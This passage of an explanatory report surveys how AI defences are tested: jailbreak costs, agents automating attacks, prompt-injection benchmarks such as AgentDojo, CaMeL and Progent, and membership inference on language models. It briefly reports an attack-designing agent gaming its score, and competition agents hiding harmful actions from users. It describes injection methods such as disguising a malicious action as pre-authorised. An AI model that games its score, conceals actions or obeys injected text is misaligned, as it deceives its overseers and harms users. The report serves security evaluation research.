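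But their own data weaken the objection, because the attacks didn't need unlimited resources. When the evolutionary search succeeded against a defended model, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. An attacker could make that many queries in an afternoon. Adding a defence multiplied the median for a given model by at most about 3.5. These medians leave out the goals that the search never achieved, so they understate the effort a defence adds.

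Encryption is secure in practice because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors does not have this kind of security, since many attackers can rent such a cluster.

A better response to the objection is to measure how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. A verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would hide much of this difference. But a cost estimate also depends on which attacks the testers try, and someone with a better idea might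 break the stronger models for much less than $14,000.

### Handing the search to AI agents

If adaptive attacks require studying each defence, AI agents might be able to do that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this on image defences. They started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, often because it relied on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code.

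The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them. It can also read the paper. It must return altered versions of the pictures, and the attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program measures the accuracy, so the test needs no judge model. A success is the same kind of result that researchers publish.

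General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that worked in four stages: run the defence, make it possible to compute a gradient, try a single step along the gradient, and extend this into a full search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When a defence had hidden gradients that led the search in a useless direction, the agent never found a fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published several in 2018.

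Some failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so a test on clean code alone would have greatly overstated how useful it is to a researcher.

Later in 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. A combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and raised the best score on real defences from 21% to 37%. These results are more than a year older than the best models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

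Agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (March 2026), algorithms designed by AI agents succeeded up to 80% of the time in a test where none of 33 published algorithms exceeded 50%. The study did not compare the agents with human experts. The agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas, and one began to game its score once it stopped finding real improvements, so the researchers had to check the results on goals it hadn't seen. They propose that every new defence should at least have to survive such attacks.

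These results count against Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The work they had in mind includes reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it, and by 2025 agents could do this for more than a third of the real defences in the benchmark. The results don't refute the harder part of the claim, that a tester can't rely on an automatic procedure for every defence.

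### Can automated search replace human testers?

The most direct comparison comes from 29 scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study that both the evolutionary search and the competition participants attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. However, this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people, any of whom could score the success, much like comparing a one-shot rate with the best-of-K rate discussed earlier. Several runs of the search would probably have done better than one.

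The search looks much stronger when compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The data therefore show that a large, motivated group beats one run of an algorithm, but a single skilled person may not.

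The share of human submissions that succeed is also a poor measure of a defence, even if the successful attacks are good evidence that it can fail. The competition included versions of its challenges with and without a defence, and didn't tell participants which was which. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard is a filter that only blocks text, so it can't make attacks more effective. The difference must come from who submitted, how often and what they had already learned.

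Automated search can already replace people in many cases when the goal is to show that a defence fails, because one working attack is enough, regardless of how it was found. It is also cheaper and easier to repeat. But it is less reliable for showing that a defence holds. In nearly a third of the scenarios, the one automated run found no working attack, while at least one human participant did. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks, which suggests that it may miss weaknesses that require one.

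That comparison used 2025 models, and agents have improved since. Neither AutoAdvExBench nor *Claudini* compared its agents with human experts on the same defences, so the gap may have narrowed or closed without showing up in their results. For now, Nasr and colleagues still seem right to advise that designers spend some time attacking their defences by hand and publish them in a form that makes it easy for others to do the same.

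## Testing agents against prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending emails or paying bills. Prompt injection usually aims to cause such an action, so a program can check whether the attack succeeded, for instance by looking in the outbox. This avoids most of the disagreements about judges that affect jailbreak tests. It also avoids a problem specific to prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model acting as judge might read the injected text too, and a good enough attack could hijack both the judge and the agent.

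The drawback is that someone has to build a simulated world for the agent to act in. The results depend on that world's tasks and tools, the places where the attacker's text can appear, and the code that checks the outcome. A mistake in any of these can distort the attack success rate (ASR) as badly as a poor judge can.

### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates four applications, each with its own user tasks and attacker goals. It creates security test cases by pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same application.

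| Application | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each case runs in four steps:

1. The software fills the application with invented data, such as emails or bank transactions.
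2. It inserts the attacker's text at a point that an outsider could control and that the agent has to read to do the user's task, such as the body of an email.
3. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools that read or change the data until it considers the task finished.
4. Two short programs, one written for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal, inspect the resulting data and decide whether each was achieved.

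AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injected text. The ASR is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. As *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence, points out, an agent can do what both the user and the attacker want in the same case, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to the attacker. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, an attack counted only if the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's. Their automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so the human competitors faced a harder test.

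In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), an agent running on GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. Their paper gives the attack success rate against this agent as 47.7% in one table and 57.7% in another. Cohere's Command R+ had an attack success rate of only 1%, but it also completed only a quarter of the user tasks. They found that weak models often accept the attacker's instructions and then fail to carry them out. Their benchmark, AgentDojo, lets a tester check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. If the agent can't achieve a goal even when its own user asks, a failed attack with that goal isn't evidence that the agent resists prompt injection.

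The set of cases has also changed. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, and all 320 of the added ones are in Workspace, raising its share of the total from 38% to 59%. Some of the new goals, which involve stealing data in bulk, came from *AgentDojo Inspect*, a US government version. An ASR averaged over all cases can therefore differ between versions even if the agent is the same.

### Defences that stop the agent

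Suppose an undefended agent completes 70 of 100 user tasks under attack, and the attacker achieves 40 of 100 goals. Someone then adds a detector that ignores its input and halts 80% of runs at random before the agent has done anything. On average, the agent now completes 14 tasks and the attacker achieves 8 goals. The attack success rate (ASR) has fallen from 40% to 8%, even though the detector can't distinguish an attack from harmless text. The problem is visible in the utility score, which has also fallen by a factor of five.

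Real detectors can come close to this. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a test of agents on long conversational tasks. A commonly used detector cut the ASR from 56% to 0%, but benign utility fell from 52% to 7%. Halting runs at random would have cut the ASR to between 7% and 8% with the same loss of benign utility. The detector was more useful on AgentDojo, where it cut the ASR by a factor of seven, from 58% to 8%, while benign utility halved from 83% to 41%.

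InjecAgent, another benchmark, can't expose such a defence, because it has no utility score at all.

### Flaws in the environments

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also audited the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. The agent then failed the user's task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks were too strict. In one Slack task, the agent had to send a summary to a colleague. The check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and an extra note failed. After the researchers corrected such cases, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

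They found a worse fault in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool controlled by the attacker. The benchmark added such tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The utility score was also faulty, because an agent that called every available tool could get full marks without doing the task properly.

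A check on the final state can also hide partial successes. One AgentDojo goal requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded an ASR of 0% for this goal, although the agent often did one of the two. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends examining everything the agent did, not only the outcome. Agents may also be able to interfere with the scoring. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks in general, found that many do not isolate the agent from the system that evaluates it.

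Even a faultless check covers only the places where the tester put the attacker's text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with identical injected text either in the result a tool returned, as in the usual test, or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Moving the text from the result to the description raised the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 9% to 75% and lowered it for GPT-4.1 from 55% to 7%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order, compared with about 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. For most models, however, the usual test missed little, understating the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

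The simulated applications are also simpler than real ones. An AgentDojo agent has at most 28 tools and handles one request at a time, so the benchmark can't test an injection that waits for a later request unless someone modifies it. Other benchmarks use a language model to imitate the tools, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the model can't reproduce every external effect of an action.

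Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but many use only a fixed attack that came with it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that such tests can miss weaknesses in a defence. PromptArmor, which detects and removes injected text, had a published attack success rate of 0.5% on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on the Slack cases in three stages, using known attacks, then more deceptive ones, then a language model that adapted its attempts to the defence. The attack success rate reached 76%. For their own defence, in which a model rewrites every tool result to leave out suspicious instructions, the rate rose from 0% to 30%.

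### Restricting actions from outside the model

PromptArmor and the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested mostly try to recognise malicious text or make the model ignore it. Another approach is to limit what the model can do if it is fooled. In a simple version included in AgentDojo, the agent picks the tools it needs for the user's request before reading any untrusted text, and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails then can't send any. This cut GPT-4o's ASR to about 7%. But in 17% of the security cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

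CaMeL, from 2025, separates the work more thoroughly. One model turns the trusted user's request into a program, while another, with restricted powers, reads untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks this before any tool acts. Progent, also from 2025, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them during the task.

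Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare the published results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL can reduce task completion much more with other models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a benign utility of 54% for CaMeL with GPT-4o, compared with 83% in their own runs without a defence.

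CaMeL's guarantee is conditional. If the data is labelled correctly and the policy is right, untrusted text can't cause a forbidden action, however the attacker words it. No list of attacks could establish that. But the guarantee leaves several things open:

- It doesn't cover harm done by text alone. A planted sentence in a hotel listing may still persuade the agent to recommend that hotel.
- Information can leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used error conditions that an attacker can trigger.
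- Labels can be wrong from the start, for example if the user pastes in text from an attacker and the system treats it as the user's own.
- Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar because an email asks for it. CaMeL then asks the user to approve the action, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

Testers therefore still have to measure how many tasks the agent completes, how often it asks for approval and what the defence costs to run. For Progent, they also have to test whether an attacker can trick the model that writes the rules.

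### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing agents against prompt injection. The attacker knows the defence and its policy, and may optimise the injected text, disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving an action or look for indirect leaks. The tester reports the attack success rate (ASR), utility relative to an undefended agent, the rate of approval requests and the extra computation.

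They then ran a first, much smaller test on Progent. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that also wrote Progent's rules. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, with all the attacker goals, three times. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless step that had already been authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it.

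| Application | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because the attack success rate fell by a factor of ten and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In Workspace, the defence halved utility even though no attacks had succeeded without it. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

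The adaptive attack result is less informative. The attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They didn't try it on the undefended agent, which would have shown whether the attack was simply weak. They also didn't test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights or attacks that use only permitted actions. Progent's designers had reported similar ASRs, about 0.5% to 4.2%, under adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, but both sets of results come from people with an interest in the approach. Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools on it, say that their test doesn't establish that such defences are robust.

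### Agents that browse the web

Web agents click through pages as a person would, often working from screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark for them. It combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm (a malicious download, a fake login and a permission request), which gives 180 pages for each of two types of agent. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, and the screenshots don't show where their buttons lead.

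The benchmark measures how far an attack gets by recording whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action before the defence intervenes. It checks each stage using page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, so it does not need a judge model.

In the adaptive attack, a language model had up to ten tries at each page and received feedback from the defence. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times and scored only those runs, so the result isn't a best-of-10 rate. The harmful action succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 11 defences for one type of agent and 10 for the other. But the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded 89% and 92% of the time with no defence, and most defences barely changed that. So the average mainly shows that these defences don't work against this kind of pop-up.

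Adapting the attack mattered for the few defenses that had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, had held the fixed attack's success rate to 16% on agents that also read the page's code. But nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. The adaptive attack raised the success rate to 81%.

The researchers also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. After that, no attack on those pages succeeded, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one type of agent and to 77% for the other. All the main tests used one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and none of the defences was a fixed policy like CaMeL's. The attack pages also worked on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

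### Public competitions

Competitions bring in more varied attacks than one research team could devise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge in March and April 2025 that covered 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

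Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and Gemini in all 37.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer, as judged by a language model. This requirement lowers the success rates. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate is about 8 times that of Opus 4.5, rather than 17 times.

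Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-message attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also count every participant's failed experiments, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better.

The results of a static test set also depend on which models its attacks were collected from. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks collected from the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a static test set built from attacks on weak models would have made Opus 4.5 look invulnerable. Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)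 lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new contest that targets agents as companies deploy them.

### Injection rates in system cards

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic has reported injection success by number of attempts. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

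The same model therefore has a rate of 0.5%, 4.7% or 63%, depending on who attacks, how often and what counts as success.

The attack success rate also depends on the type of agent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, the latter figure was 57.1%.

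More recent figures are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but even if these were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

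Progress hasn't been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card gave this decline little prominence under a reassuring headline.

Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave no rates by number of attempts. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 reports attack success rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but these figures come from a comparison Anthropic published to introduce its own model.

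## Testing whether a model was trained on given data

A language model's training data is usually secret, so a tester can't look up whether it included a particular article. Membership inference means trying to work this out from the model's behaviour. A hospital might use it to test whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on, and an author might use it to support a copyright claim. Researchers also use it to check whether a model has forgotten data, though this use has problems that are described later.

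Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the task as a guessing game:

1. A referee draws a training set at random from a larger population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a member (a piece of data from the training set) or a non-member (a new piece from the same population).
3. The attacker receives the chosen piece, can query the model and sample the population, and guesses which kind it is.

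Members (examples in the training data) and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker who ignores the model can't expect to guess correctly more than half the time. Doing better requires information from the model. Most attacks score each candidate and guess "member" if the score passes a threshold. An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it identifies, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members.

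### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, called members, so the attack labels an example a member when its loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, and the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it labeled members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, it was right every time. The attack could therefore identify some pictures that had not been used for training, but it could not reliably identify any that had.

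Two attacks with the same average accuracy can pose very different privacy risks. Suppose one attack identifies 1,000 people in a population of a million with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are right 50.05% of the time, but the first violates the privacy of 1,000 people, while the attacker learns almost nothing about anyone from the second.

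Many papers report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those with so many false positives that no attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

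False positives matter even more outside the game, because most real candidates are non-members, as *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) points out. Suppose an attacker has a million records, of which 1,000 were in the training set:

| TPR | FPR | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 399,600 | 0.15% |
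| 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 7.8% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 10 | 69% |

The attack in the first row would be right 60% of the time in the guessing game, but here it is almost always wrong when it labels an example as training data. The other two rows use rates that Carlini and colleagues measured for their attack on CIFAR-10 at two thresholds.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack fails because some pictures are easy. A good classifier recognises an ordinary picture of a horse whether or not that picture was in its training set. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues instead compares the model's confidence with what would be normal for that particular picture:

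1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" of the same kind as the target model on random samples of data, so that half of them have the picture in their training set and half don't.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the probability p that it gives to the correct label and converts it to φ = log[p/(1 − p)]. These values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities don't.
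3. The attacker calculates the mean and variance of φ separately for the models with the picture and the models without it, which gives two bell curves.
4. The attacker calculates φ for the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) / (height of the "without" curve at φ)

The attacker guesses "member" if Λ is above a threshold chosen to keep the FPR low.

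Suppose the target model is 99.6% confident about a picture, so φ is about 5.5. If the picture is unusual, the shadow models trained on it might average 6 and the others 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. If the picture is easy, the averages might be 6.2 and 6. Then Λ is about 0.89, so the same confidence is slight evidence against membership.

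Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Average accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest average accuracy of the four, but it is the second best at confidently identifying members of the training set. It makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures.

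According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at extremely low false positive rates for an attacker who sees only a model's outputs. Its success is closely related to the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss, which a developer can check without running an attack.

### What changes with language models

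A CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes to train, so an attacker can train hundreds, but training even one large language model can cost millions of dollars. This cost also affects tests for poisoned data. The guessing game also assumes a known training set, clearly separate pieces of data, and non-members from the same population as the members. Rando and colleagues argue that language models undermine all three assumptions. Developers rarely disclose their data, the data is full of duplicates and near-duplicates, and there is usually no held-out set from the same source.

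Near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as a member. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, studied the Pile, a public collection of text with an official test set that developers leave out of training. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article from the test set also occurred somewhere in the training data. For GitHub code, the average was 77%. A model may therefore have learned much of a "non-member" from other documents.

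The opposite problem arises when someone changes a member slightly. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each of a set of training texts with a random one. The loss attack flagged none of the altered texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. This is correct by the strict definition, since the altered texts were not in the training set, but a company worried about a leaked launch date would not care about a one-word difference. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can also preserve sensitive information without matching the original.

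Other attacks make the reverse mistake. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag items that were not in the training set but closely resemble one that was. They conclude that an attack may identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but not which of them was in the training set. In court, the accused developer could run the attack on similar items that were not used in training and show how often it wrongly flags them.

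### Tests that succeed without the model

When a model has no held-out data, researchers have often collected non-members afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and its non-members from articles about events after 2023. The labels are probably right for any model trained between those dates. But the two groups also differ in age, so anyone who can tell old articles from new ones can separate members from non-members without using the model.

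Duan and colleagues tested attacks on a model with 12 billion parameters. When the members and non-members were Wikipedia articles from the same period, the best attack had an AUC of 0.58. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC rose to 0.80.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then tested "blind" attacks, which use the candidate texts but not the model. These attacks relied on dates, a classifier based on which words occur, or a short list of telling phrases. On all eight test sets examined, they matched or beat the best published attack that did use the model. The table shows five of these test sets.

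| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack | What gave members away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Dates and wording |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Wording of older and newer books |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters missing from translated captions |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Format of the preface |
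| ArXiv, adjacent months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Changing research topics |

On WikiMIA, just extracting the dates in each text gave a true positive rate of 52.3%. The Project Gutenberg set was built more carefully, with all its books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the online library later, after it had changed the format of its prefaces. For example, some web links now ended in .html instead of .htm. Without the formatting, the blind attack still had a true positive rate of 16.6%.

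The results show that a high score on these test sets can come from the texts alone, so it isn't evidence that a model leaks its training data. This holds even if the published attacks do extract something from the models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, while many of the published attacks had no such examples. The scores in the last row of the table are also too close to support much of a conclusion.

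### Attacks on better-matched data

Duan and colleagues had already tested five attacks under cleaner conditions. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, drawing members from the training set and non-members from the official test set. The attacks did little better than chance. Against the largest model, their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56 on the Pile as a whole, and GitHub code was the only part where any exceeded 0.6. The researchers suggested that a model trained about once on a huge collection retains little of any one document, and that overlap between documents makes any remaining trace harder to detect.

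To test the effect of overlap, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.52 to 0.67. However, this filter makes the non-members less typical than the members, which recreates the problem it was meant to investigate. Duan and colleagues advise against using the filter as a test.

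*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how even ordinary removal of duplicates can bias a membership test. If both copies of a rare document land in the training set, one is removed, but if both land in the test set and the tester compares test documents only with training documents, both stay. Rare documents then become more common among non-members. On some versions of the Pile test processed this way, a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids the problem, but that is impossible once the model exists.

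Their alternative uses the order in which a model processes its training data. Developers shuffle the data first, so the documents processed before a given point come from the same population as those processed later. Wang and colleagues took a saved copy of each Pythia model from partway through training and treated the earlier documents as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind attacks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected. Six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance. The margin of error was about ±0.025, so a small leak could have gone unnoticed.

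None of these attacks trained shadow models, so they may have failed only because they were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 shadow models per attack in most experiments.

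LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC was only between 0.55 and 0.70 when models were trained for one pass over a standard amount of data. The AUC didn't rise steadily with model size. Repeating the data made models more vulnerable. Over ten passes, the AUC for one model rose from 0.57 to 0.80.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA was most confident about in one experiment, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The model therefore leaked some information about its training data, but the attack gave only weak evidence about any single text. Its guesses about individual texts also often changed when the researchers retrained the target model with the data in a different order. Hayes and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on what weaker, more practical attacks could achieve in the same setting. The results don't limit what a better attack could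 do, and a billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose training data is all public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50. The best attacks reached 0.68, including one of the oldest and simplest, which divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size.

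The compression attack did far better than its average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it had an AUC of 0.99 against the largest model. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other texts, and the number of copies in the training data didn't explain the difference. So membership inference can work very well on some kinds of data, even without shadow models.

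The 0.68 may still be too high an estimate for typical text. Removing non-members that overlap with the training data resembles the selection that raised AUCs in the experiment by Duan and colleagues. A language model might detect that the remaining non-members are unusual even if a classifier that looks only at words does not. A poorly matched test can make an attack look either better or worse than it is. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the members of one mathematics set, the AUC of the loss attack rose by 0.29 and that of the compression attack fell by 0.31.

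### Proving that a text was used

An author who accuses a developer of using a particular text needs more than an attack that works on average. They have to show that the model would probably not behave as it does if the text had been left out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, write the false positive rate for a text x as

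FPR = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], for models f trained on D without x

Here D is the rest of the training data, T is a measurement such as the loss on x, and S is the range of values that the author treats as proof. The probability is taken over repeated training runs, which each produce a slightly different model. Estimating it requires counterfactual models, trained in the same way but without x. Outsiders can't make these for a commercial chatbot, because they don't know the data or the training method and couldn't afford the training.

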